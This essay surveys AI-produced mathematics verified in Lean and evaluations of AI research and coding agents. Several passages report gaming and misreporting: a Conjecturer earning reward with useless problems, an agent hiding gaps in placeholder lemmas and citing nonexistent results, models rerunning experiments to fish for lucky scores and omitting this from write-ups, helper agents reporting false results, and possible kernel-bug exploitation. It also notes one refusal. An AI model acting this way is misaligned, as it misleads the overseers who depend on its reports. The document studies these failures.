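Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept self-play going for longer by giving the model a third role, the Guide, alongside the Solver and the Conjecturer. The Solver tries to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean. For each statement it hasn't proved, the Conjecturer writes an easier, related one. The Guide scores the new statement for relevance and clarity, and the Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

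Without the Guide, the Conjecturer earned rewards for useless problems. More than 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements, but they didn't help it prove the original ones. When the Conjecturer had neither the Guide nor the unproved statements to work from, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

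With all three roles, a 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the statements than a model almost a hundred times its size did in four attempts at each. It also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning had never proved, after about 1,200 attempts at each. That comparison is somewhat biased toward self-play, because Bailey and colleagues chose those statements because the other method had failed to prove them, and self-play had twice as many attempts in total. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning might also have proved some of them. It is fairer to compare the share of all the statements that each method would eventually prove, which they estimate is 7% higher for self-play.

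This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to prove more by setting itself problems, and because Lean checks the proofs, lucky guesses don't count. People still chose the target statements. They also wrote the Guide's instructions, after noting what was wrong with the problems from a long trial run. The statements came from collections of school and undergraduate mathematics, so unlike a proof of an open conjecture, the proofs were new to the model but not to mathematicians.

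## AI proofs checked by computer

Nobody has an answer key for an open problem, so an expert would normally have to read every attempted proof. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a computer can check it instead.

### How Lean checks a proof

Someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement. A person or an AI then supplies a proof, and Lean checks every step. Here are two small theorems with their proofs:

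```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

In each line, the statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof `rfl` makes Lean calculate both sides and check that they are equal. If the 4 were a 5, Lean would reject the proof. The second theorem covers every pair of natural numbers, so Lean can't check it by calculating each case. Its proof applies an earlier theorem from Lean's library.

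Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands that each carry out a small piece of reasoning. Lean lists the goals that remain after each tactic, and the proof is complete when none are left. A writer can put `sorry` in place of a missing piece. Lean accepts this as a temporary gap, so a finished proof must not contain it.

The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, does the final check. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass the kernel before anyone counts it as correct. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof by a mathematician, a language model or a random guesser. It is a sound verifier, provided it has no bugs.

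Proofs in Lean can also build on Mathlib, a shared library written by over 700 people. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Translating a known proof into a form a computer can check, called formalising it, used to be very slow. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

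### Problems from two catalogues

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than 1,200 open problems, and volunteers have written some of them in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on all 353 problems that were available in Lean. The agent solved nine for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years.

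The agent starts with a Lean file that has `sorry` where the proof should be. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, and Lean reports any errors, which the model uses in its next edit. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. The full system also has AlphaProof, a program trained on Olympiad problems, which tries to fill small gaps. Many copies of the model work at once and share their attempts, and a cheaper model ranks them by how promising they look.

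Problem 125, from 1996, is an example. Let A contain the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let B contain the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Most small numbers are the sum of a member of A and a member of B, but 62 is not, because the largest members of A and B below 62 are 40 and 21, which add up to only 61. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

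The agent proved that they do not. For suitable values of N, the share gets arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses the gaps that the sums leave where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. In one run, the model gave AlphaProof the main difficulty as a single step, which AlphaProof failed to prove. The model then split it into three smaller steps, and AlphaProof proved them all.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). It proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

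A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing proofs and checking them with Lean, later solved the same nine Erdős problems. On two of the hardest, the full system cost between half and a fifth as much as the simple agent, but on the others it cost about twice as much. The comparison favours the simple agent slightly less than it seems to, because nobody ran that agent on the 344 problems that the full system had failed to solve. AlphaProof alone and the simple agent with smaller versions of Gemini each solved none of the nine. The ability to find these proofs therefore came mostly from the strong language model, with Lean correcting it.

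### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 in this case. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) puts it as the claim that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2.

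Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. Both made important contributions. They started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a similar problem about polynomial equations. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial in which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

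The difficulty was that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then did much of the work. It proposed a long chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between highly symmetric functions, with each link imitating one extra repeat of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, or a thousand links when X is a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he counts this among tens of such moments and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

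A person narrowed the search at first and the model narrowed it later. Whether the proof meets the Mind Matters demand for an "independent" solution is debatable, but the model's role does not fit the idea that only people can do the narrowing. Alpöge was not an expert in some of the mathematics that Claude used. The timeline began with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so part of the inspiration came from another company's AI work. According to Mowshowitz, a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

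Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks.

The first check was on the statement, which people had written and vetted before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it into Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can read that in a minute. For the second check, dozens of people compiled the whole library without errors. For the third, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of those 17 million lines was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several kernels, written by different people in different programming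 languages, accepted the proof. The kernels checked an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein made his own checks at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the results depend on. These results include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. (Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude's help, but the kernels gave the verdicts and anyone can repeat them with his scripts.)

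Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The shorter version proves the same theorems, word for word, and six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's test, which took five hours.

People can check the proof much better than they understand it. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove, while the Lean version has no such gaps.

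### A counterexample in five pages

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a much shorter proof that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every vector in a space linearly, so doubling a vector doubles the result. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat space that the operator maps into itself. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis maps the axis to itself and the horizontal plane through the origin to itself.

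The problem is about infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. One operator on these lists, or vectors, puts a 0 at the front and moves every entry along one place. The lists that start with 0 form an invariant subspace, because the operator turns each of them into another list that starts with 0. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace (one that contains its own limits) other than zero and the whole space.

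The answer is no, because an internal Claude model found an operator that has none. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that the machine check succeeded. So an AI proof of a famous result can be short enough for people to read.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three kernels accepted the Lean version. The audit also examined which problem the formal statement describes. Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but need not have angles between them. A proof about the wrong kind of space could therefore have passed every kernel and added little. The Lean statement does describe the kind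 of space in the open problem.

### How many famous problems have fallen

The Riemann hypothesis could have been a lucky exception, so in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many were solved. AI, or people with a lot of help from it, had resolved many of them. The most resolved from the top 100 in any earlier year was four, but 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

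Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found nearly the same share, 21%, among the 372 problems that OpenAI announced results on in October. Most of the rest were general proofs. A high share of counterexamples would have suited the sceptics, because a computer can sometimes find one by trying a vast number of objects, without a new argument. But the invariant subspace counterexample is an infinite-dimensional object, so nobody could find it by running through a list.

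We can infer little from these counts about how often an attempt succeeds. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major problems and reported results on roughly one in eleven, and the model had fully solved only 63% of those. Someone who picks one hard problem for a model should still expect it to fail. But these failures do not support the claim that models cannot produce new reasoning at all.

### What people still fixed

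People had chosen the axioms. The Riemann and invariant subspace proofs both use only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, under these axioms, logically equivalent statements are equal, one can pick an object from any non-empty collection, and one can treat objects as equal after proving them equivalent in a chosen sense. None of the AI results above required anyone to accept a new principle of reasoning.

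Most of the questions also came from people. One exception was a conjecture about networks, posed in 1996 by Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, which the Google DeepMind agent proved. In another case, the agent chose part of the statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to prove how fast an optimisation method approaches its answer, and left the method's step sizes blank. The agent found a new sequence of step sizes and proved that it gives a better guarantee than the known one.

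A proof can pass the checker and still not establish the intended theorem if the formal statement misstates that theorem or the checker has a bug.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

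If a mistake makes the formal statement false, it would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement if the proof checker's kernel works. A more dangerous mistake makes the statement easier than the real problem. The proof then passes the check, and people may believe that the real problem has been solved.

AI agents run into such mistakes because they prove the statement as written. The Google DeepMind agent first solved two of its Erdős problems under one reading of the word "density". People then changed the statements to match what they thought Erdős had meant, and the agent solved those too. It also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real-valued functions. Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the complex version, using a group with three elements, and the agent proved that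 it worked.

Green could spot the difference at once because he wrote the question, but some statements are far too long to check so quickly. The Xena blog discusses a Lean proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. To know what this proof establishes, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. As of November, the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, since a random mistake in them would probably have made it false.

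A proof can also come with Lean code that proves something else. Xena counts 290 OpenAI results that had Lean code in October, and in about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean file proves a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had not claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" next to the title could easily have been misled.

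Even when the theorem in Lean is the right one, the written proof may contain errors. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two proofs do not correspond. An AI that translates a faulty argument into Lean may repair it without reporting the error, because its only task is to produce a file that Lean accepts. The mismatch makes the written paper less trustworthy, but the Lean version still proves the theorem.

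They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding which programs halt. Like the other impossibility theorems, this one is about the worst case. People can't resolve every ambiguity either, so Green had to explain what he meant.

### Loopholes in the checker

In July 2026, Lean accepted a proof it should have rejected. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda, a kernel written by someone else to catch this kind of error.

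*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the file passed both checkers. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. The old nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let through the expression the file had there. Three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

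Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, was sceptical of adding a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and compares it to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. But soon afterwards OpenAI helped search for more bugs, using an AI that specialises in security, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all the new ones. Two checkers can fail together, but this seems to require two separate bugs and someone looking for them.

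The second fake proof came from a security company. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a very short file that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The file exploited a fault outside the kernel's own logic, in how Lean handles pieces of text. A later version fixed the fault. The company found it while GPT-5.6 was reviewing the code.

A model pushed to finish a proof might look for such a bug instead, much as MiniMax's model learned to fool its AI judge. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this in Lean without being asked. As a precaution, though, he supervised Claude while it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche can never accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) adds in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Gödel's second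 incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Con-leche was among the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof a few weeks later.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tried out several tricks on small files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The ones that relied on misleading definitions got past every kernel. Each kind of flaw needs its own check:

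| Flaw | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| A statement or definition that does not mean what it seems to | Have a person read it |
| An extra axiom, or a `sorry` | List everything that the theorem assumes |
| A step that never reached the kernel | Run every step through the kernel again |
| A bug in the kernel | Use a current version of a separately written kernel |

Computers can do all of these except the first. The Riemann proof is in a strong position because its statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already vetted.

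### Proof and understanding

Some mathematicians accept that these proofs are correct but doubt that correctness is enough. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) returns to David Hilbert's definition, from about a century ago, of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians liked to boast that this gave them absolute truth, which Nesterov calls a "convenient lie" because, as far as he knows, nobody has ever submitted a paper with proofs in that form. They wrote their proofs to convince other people.

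He compares this with software. Anyone can now train a neural network that beats a chess grandmaster, and people call it a working program even though no one can explain from its weights what it has learned about chess. By Hilbert's definition, the Riemann proof is likewise a proof, even if no one ever follows it.

The claim about AI concerns whether a machine can produce valid reasoning, so Hilbert's standard is the right one to apply. Whether people learn anything from that reasoning is a separate question, and a serious one for mathematicians. The answer varies from one AI proof to another, as the five pages on invariant subspaces show.

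In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who refuses to believe it until forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, and Friedman believes the theorems it has checked, but he considers that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. He was also troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day the papers came out.

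Friedman is right about what he personally knows, but mathematicians rely on authority all the time, since few have worked through every theorem they cite. Lean is an unusually good authority because every step it checks is public and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, as dozens of people did for the Riemann proof in a day. Friedman's argument is a good reason to keep studying the proofs, but not a reason to think they are wrong.

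### Who decided that the proofs were right

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim about generation. The problems were open, so the models had no answers to copy. The proofs passed a checker that ignores style and confidence, so they did not succeed by sounding right. If the results are only recombination, then recombining familiar material can settle the Riemann hypothesis, and being restricted to recombination is not much of a limit. Human guidance does not explain all the results either. Alpöge steered Claude, but the Erdős agent and the model that found the faster shortest-paths algorithm each worked alone once given a problem statement.

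Lean did most of the validation, and the failed attempts show how much this mattered. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best attempts on a sample of the unsolved Erdős problems. They found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the problem and had the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. The agent kept doing this even when told not to. In other attempts, it relied on lemmas that it falsely described as established results from the literature. A reader might have believed these claims in an ordinary written proof, but Lean made the gaps obvious.

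Lean accepted no invalid proofs, but a rough calculation shows that a weaker checker would have accepted many. Suppose the agent had written one ordinary proof for each of the 353 problems, and nine were valid. At the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured, GPT-5.5 would have approved about 7 of the valid proofs and 92 of the invalid ones, so experts would have had to read about 99 proofs to find the 7.

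This is the division of labour in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design, but it worked far better than one would expect if models were something like retrieval systems, as he believes.

The models did exercise some judgement. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof, so a model that writes a long proof has to identify promising plans. In the Google DeepMind system, the cheaper model's rankings of unfinished attempts helped to decide which ones to continue. The rankings probably helped, since the full system was the cheapest on two of the hardest problems, although Tsoukalas and colleagues did not measure how often the rankings were right.

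OpenAI's October papers are another partial test, since more than half of them had no Lean code. By 12 November, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues mention 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Few people can have read most of the papers closely in five weeks, so the small number of withdrawals may not reflect how many papers contain errors.

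## Research and software work with no exact checker

Most research has no exact checker like Lean. A program can measure how well a new training method scores on a test, but it can't certify that the improvement is more than luck or that the idea was worthwhile. Someone has to judge that, and a model doing research alone has to do it itself. AI research is convenient for testing how well models do this, because the experiments run on computers and a model can carry out every step.

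### Choosing experiments when the score is fixed

Models look strongest when people have settled in advance what counts as success. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, the Researcher, described each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 (an Nvidia chip for AI work) and reported the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

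Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, roughly equivalent to reaching in 17 hours a score that took the best expert 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

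The 2.3 figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. There were only eight tasks, and a model's efficiency often differed between them by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks.

People had chosen the problem, data, budget and scoring program for the model, and the Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher could get a clean score for any attempt, usually within minutes. To find out how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four tasks and told it only that its work would be scored. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score.

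The models had no score to work from, so they built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it picked as likely to resemble the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score badly. This is a small example of a system going past the checker constraint, since the models had to make their own standard.

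If a model can predict the result of an experiment, it doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors from repeating the last score and the smallest errors that random variation allows. So the models can partly predict the results of experiments that haven't been run, though their predictions could be much better.

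Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the models' chosen submissions by how new they were. Most adjusted or combined published methods, a few changed a published method structurally, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% adjusted published methods, 72% combined them and 8% changed one structurally, so none contained a new component either. People also seem to solve problems of this kind by recombining, so these results don't show a limit specific to AI.

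### Mistaking luck for progress

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that did require invention. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The standard was SDPO, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

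By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains Sol had obtained improperly. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than this. When they got stuck, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a method has no effect and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is easy to mistake for a discovery. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that they did little or came from existing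 work.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). Both models had the information they needed to reject their results but presented them as successes, which would have misled a reader who relied on the write-ups. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence.

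Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a related weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. In TasteVal, though, a model would have gained little by seeking out lucky results, because the final grade came from a separate test whose scores the Researcher never saw.

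A follow-up makes it harder to interpret the Epoch AI result as direct support for the claim that models can't produce anything new. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper. If a model can't match a method even with the paper, a lack of ideas can't fully explain its failure to match the method unaided.

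The comparison also lacks a human control group. SDPO worked well enough to publish, unlike most research ideas. Some human teams given one question and 3,000 hours of chip time would surely have found nothing useful, and it would help to know how many.

### Research questions with no score

Researchers usually have to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this, using the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that data has shifted, for models that make predictions from tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question,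 plus chip time for experiments. One or two of the original papers' authors then graded its work, acting as conference reviewers.

They rejected both papers. The persona paper got 2 out of 6 and the data-shift paper got 1.

The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the ones the authors had started with.

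The reviewers thought the agents then chose data and experiments without a principled reason, contributed little and wrote papers that were almost impossible to follow. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre". The data-shift agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen called this a "huge leap" and a kind of proof by example.

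The agents also gave up on their best ideas very early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The data-shift agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another, although it had about 110 hours left. Each used less than half of its budget for running the model.

What makes this study especially useful here is that the agents could ask for a review of their own work. A separate copy of the model saw only the finished paper and judged it as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found:

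| Paper | Human expert's criticism | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | One of the measures may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of wordiness |
| Data shifts | A few failed signals don't show that none exist | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |
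| Data shifts | There is no original positive contribution | The methods are off the shelf and mostly confirm an earlier belief |

So the model was better at criticising the research than at improving it. When a review attacked the basis of a paper, the agent added caveats or narrowed the paper's claims. The reviews also mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agent gave them much the same weight. Reinforcement learning might be able to use a gap like this between criticising and improving, as it did with DeepSeek's proofs. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. GPT-4 looked fairly accurate on map colourings for the same reason. The reviews also mostly amounted to a weak rejection of papers that the experts rejected outright, which is some evidence against them.

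The agents reported their failures, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. On five occasions, the main agent caught a helper agent reporting false results. In its write-up for Epoch AI, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol left out its reruns. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same model openly reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift experiment with it. One possible explanation is that Epoch AI had given the model a number to beat, so it could gain from a lucky run.

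Sol's paper had many of the same weaknesses as the others, although it used a real example of shifted data, whereas the Claude agent had mostly made artificial ones. Sol also spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harder to please. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Even so, bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, because the reviewers' objections are specific and the agents' own reviews agree with many of them.

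Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A model could therefore judge research as reliably as people do and still be unreliable.

Researchers also have limited agreement about which research to do, an earlier step that TasteVal left out. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers this step with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with labels based on which proposal experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, so a model could disagree with nearly a quarter of them and still match a person. The labels reflect researchers' opinions of the proposals, not how the projects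 turned out.

### Proofs that people have to read

Unlike machine learning research, mathematics has a clear standard for success, but someone still has to read a proof written in ordinary language to see whether it meets that standard. A team of mathematicians organised the First Proof project, which tests models on such proofs. Nature reports that ten researchers from different fields each supplied a question whose answer they had found in their own work but not published, so no model could have seen it.

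The first round, in February 2026, was informal and open to anyone. The models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. But some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and it was hard to tell how much help people had given the models. The organisers therefore ran a second round in June with new problems and stricter rules. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part.

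Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. This is good evidence that models can generate reasoning they have not seen. It may be out of date as a measure of what they can prove, since the Riemann proof and the autumn's other results came later.

A score out of ten is much less informative about whether a model can identify its wrong answers. Two models could each solve seven problems, but one might report that it could not solve the other three while the other confidently presented false proofs for them. The second would be far less useful because a reader would have to check all ten answers. Scientific American reports that the models also produced large amounts of garbage. This suggests that they were worse at judging proofs than at finding them, since a model that reliably recognised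 its bad proofs could have withheld them.

First Proof did not test whether a model can come up with an interesting conjecture or a useful definition, so the problem constraint is mostly untested here. The organisers had no concrete proposal for measuring this.

### What software tests miss

Software seems to have a better checker than research does, because programmers write tests that automatically run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with the right ones. These tests catch crashes and wrong answers on those inputs, but they usually can't cover every input.

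Suppose a program has to identify leap years, and the tests check only 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, even though 2100 is not a leap year. Testing too few cases raises the verifier's false positive rate. Tests can also be too strict, which raises the false negative rate. A test that requires the exact error message "Invalid year" will fail a correct program that prints "Year not valid".

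Project maintainers may reject a change that passes its tests because it repeats existing code or because nobody will be able to maintain it. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) cites an earlier finding by the evaluator METR that models with high scores on older benchmarks often produced changes that maintainers would reject.

*Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, describes a benchmark based on what maintainers of open-source projects would accept. More than 20 maintainers set tasks from their own code and defined what counts as acceptable, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. At that rate, FrontierCode would pass about 19 wrong solutions for every 100 that the older tests pass from a similar set. The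 81% figure doesn't show how many wrong solutions pass in absolute terms, and Cognition was assessing its own product.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each criterion carries a weight, but a submission that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The published score is the average over five attempts, so it isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A model could score 50% by writing perfect changes half the time, or by writing changes that always earn half the marks. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which would differ between these two cases.

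FrontierCode measures the code a model writes, not whether the model can tell good code from bad. Companies such as OpenAI also use models to review code before anyone merges it, so the model has to verify code without an answer key. A company can roughly estimate how many of the model's comments were false alarms by counting how often programmers change the code after a comment, although programmers may also accept bad advice. Missed errors are much harder to count, because a bug that neither the model nor the programmer noticed goes unrecorded until something breaks. Figures from everyday use can therefore make a reviewer look better than it is, since a model that comments only on obvious bugs will have nearly all its comments accepted.

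### Evidence from real work

Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and all the information needed. At work, people have to find the relevant background themselves and notice when a request makes no sense. Observing a model in real work can show whether it can do the same, whether anyone uses its output, and how much correction that output needs.

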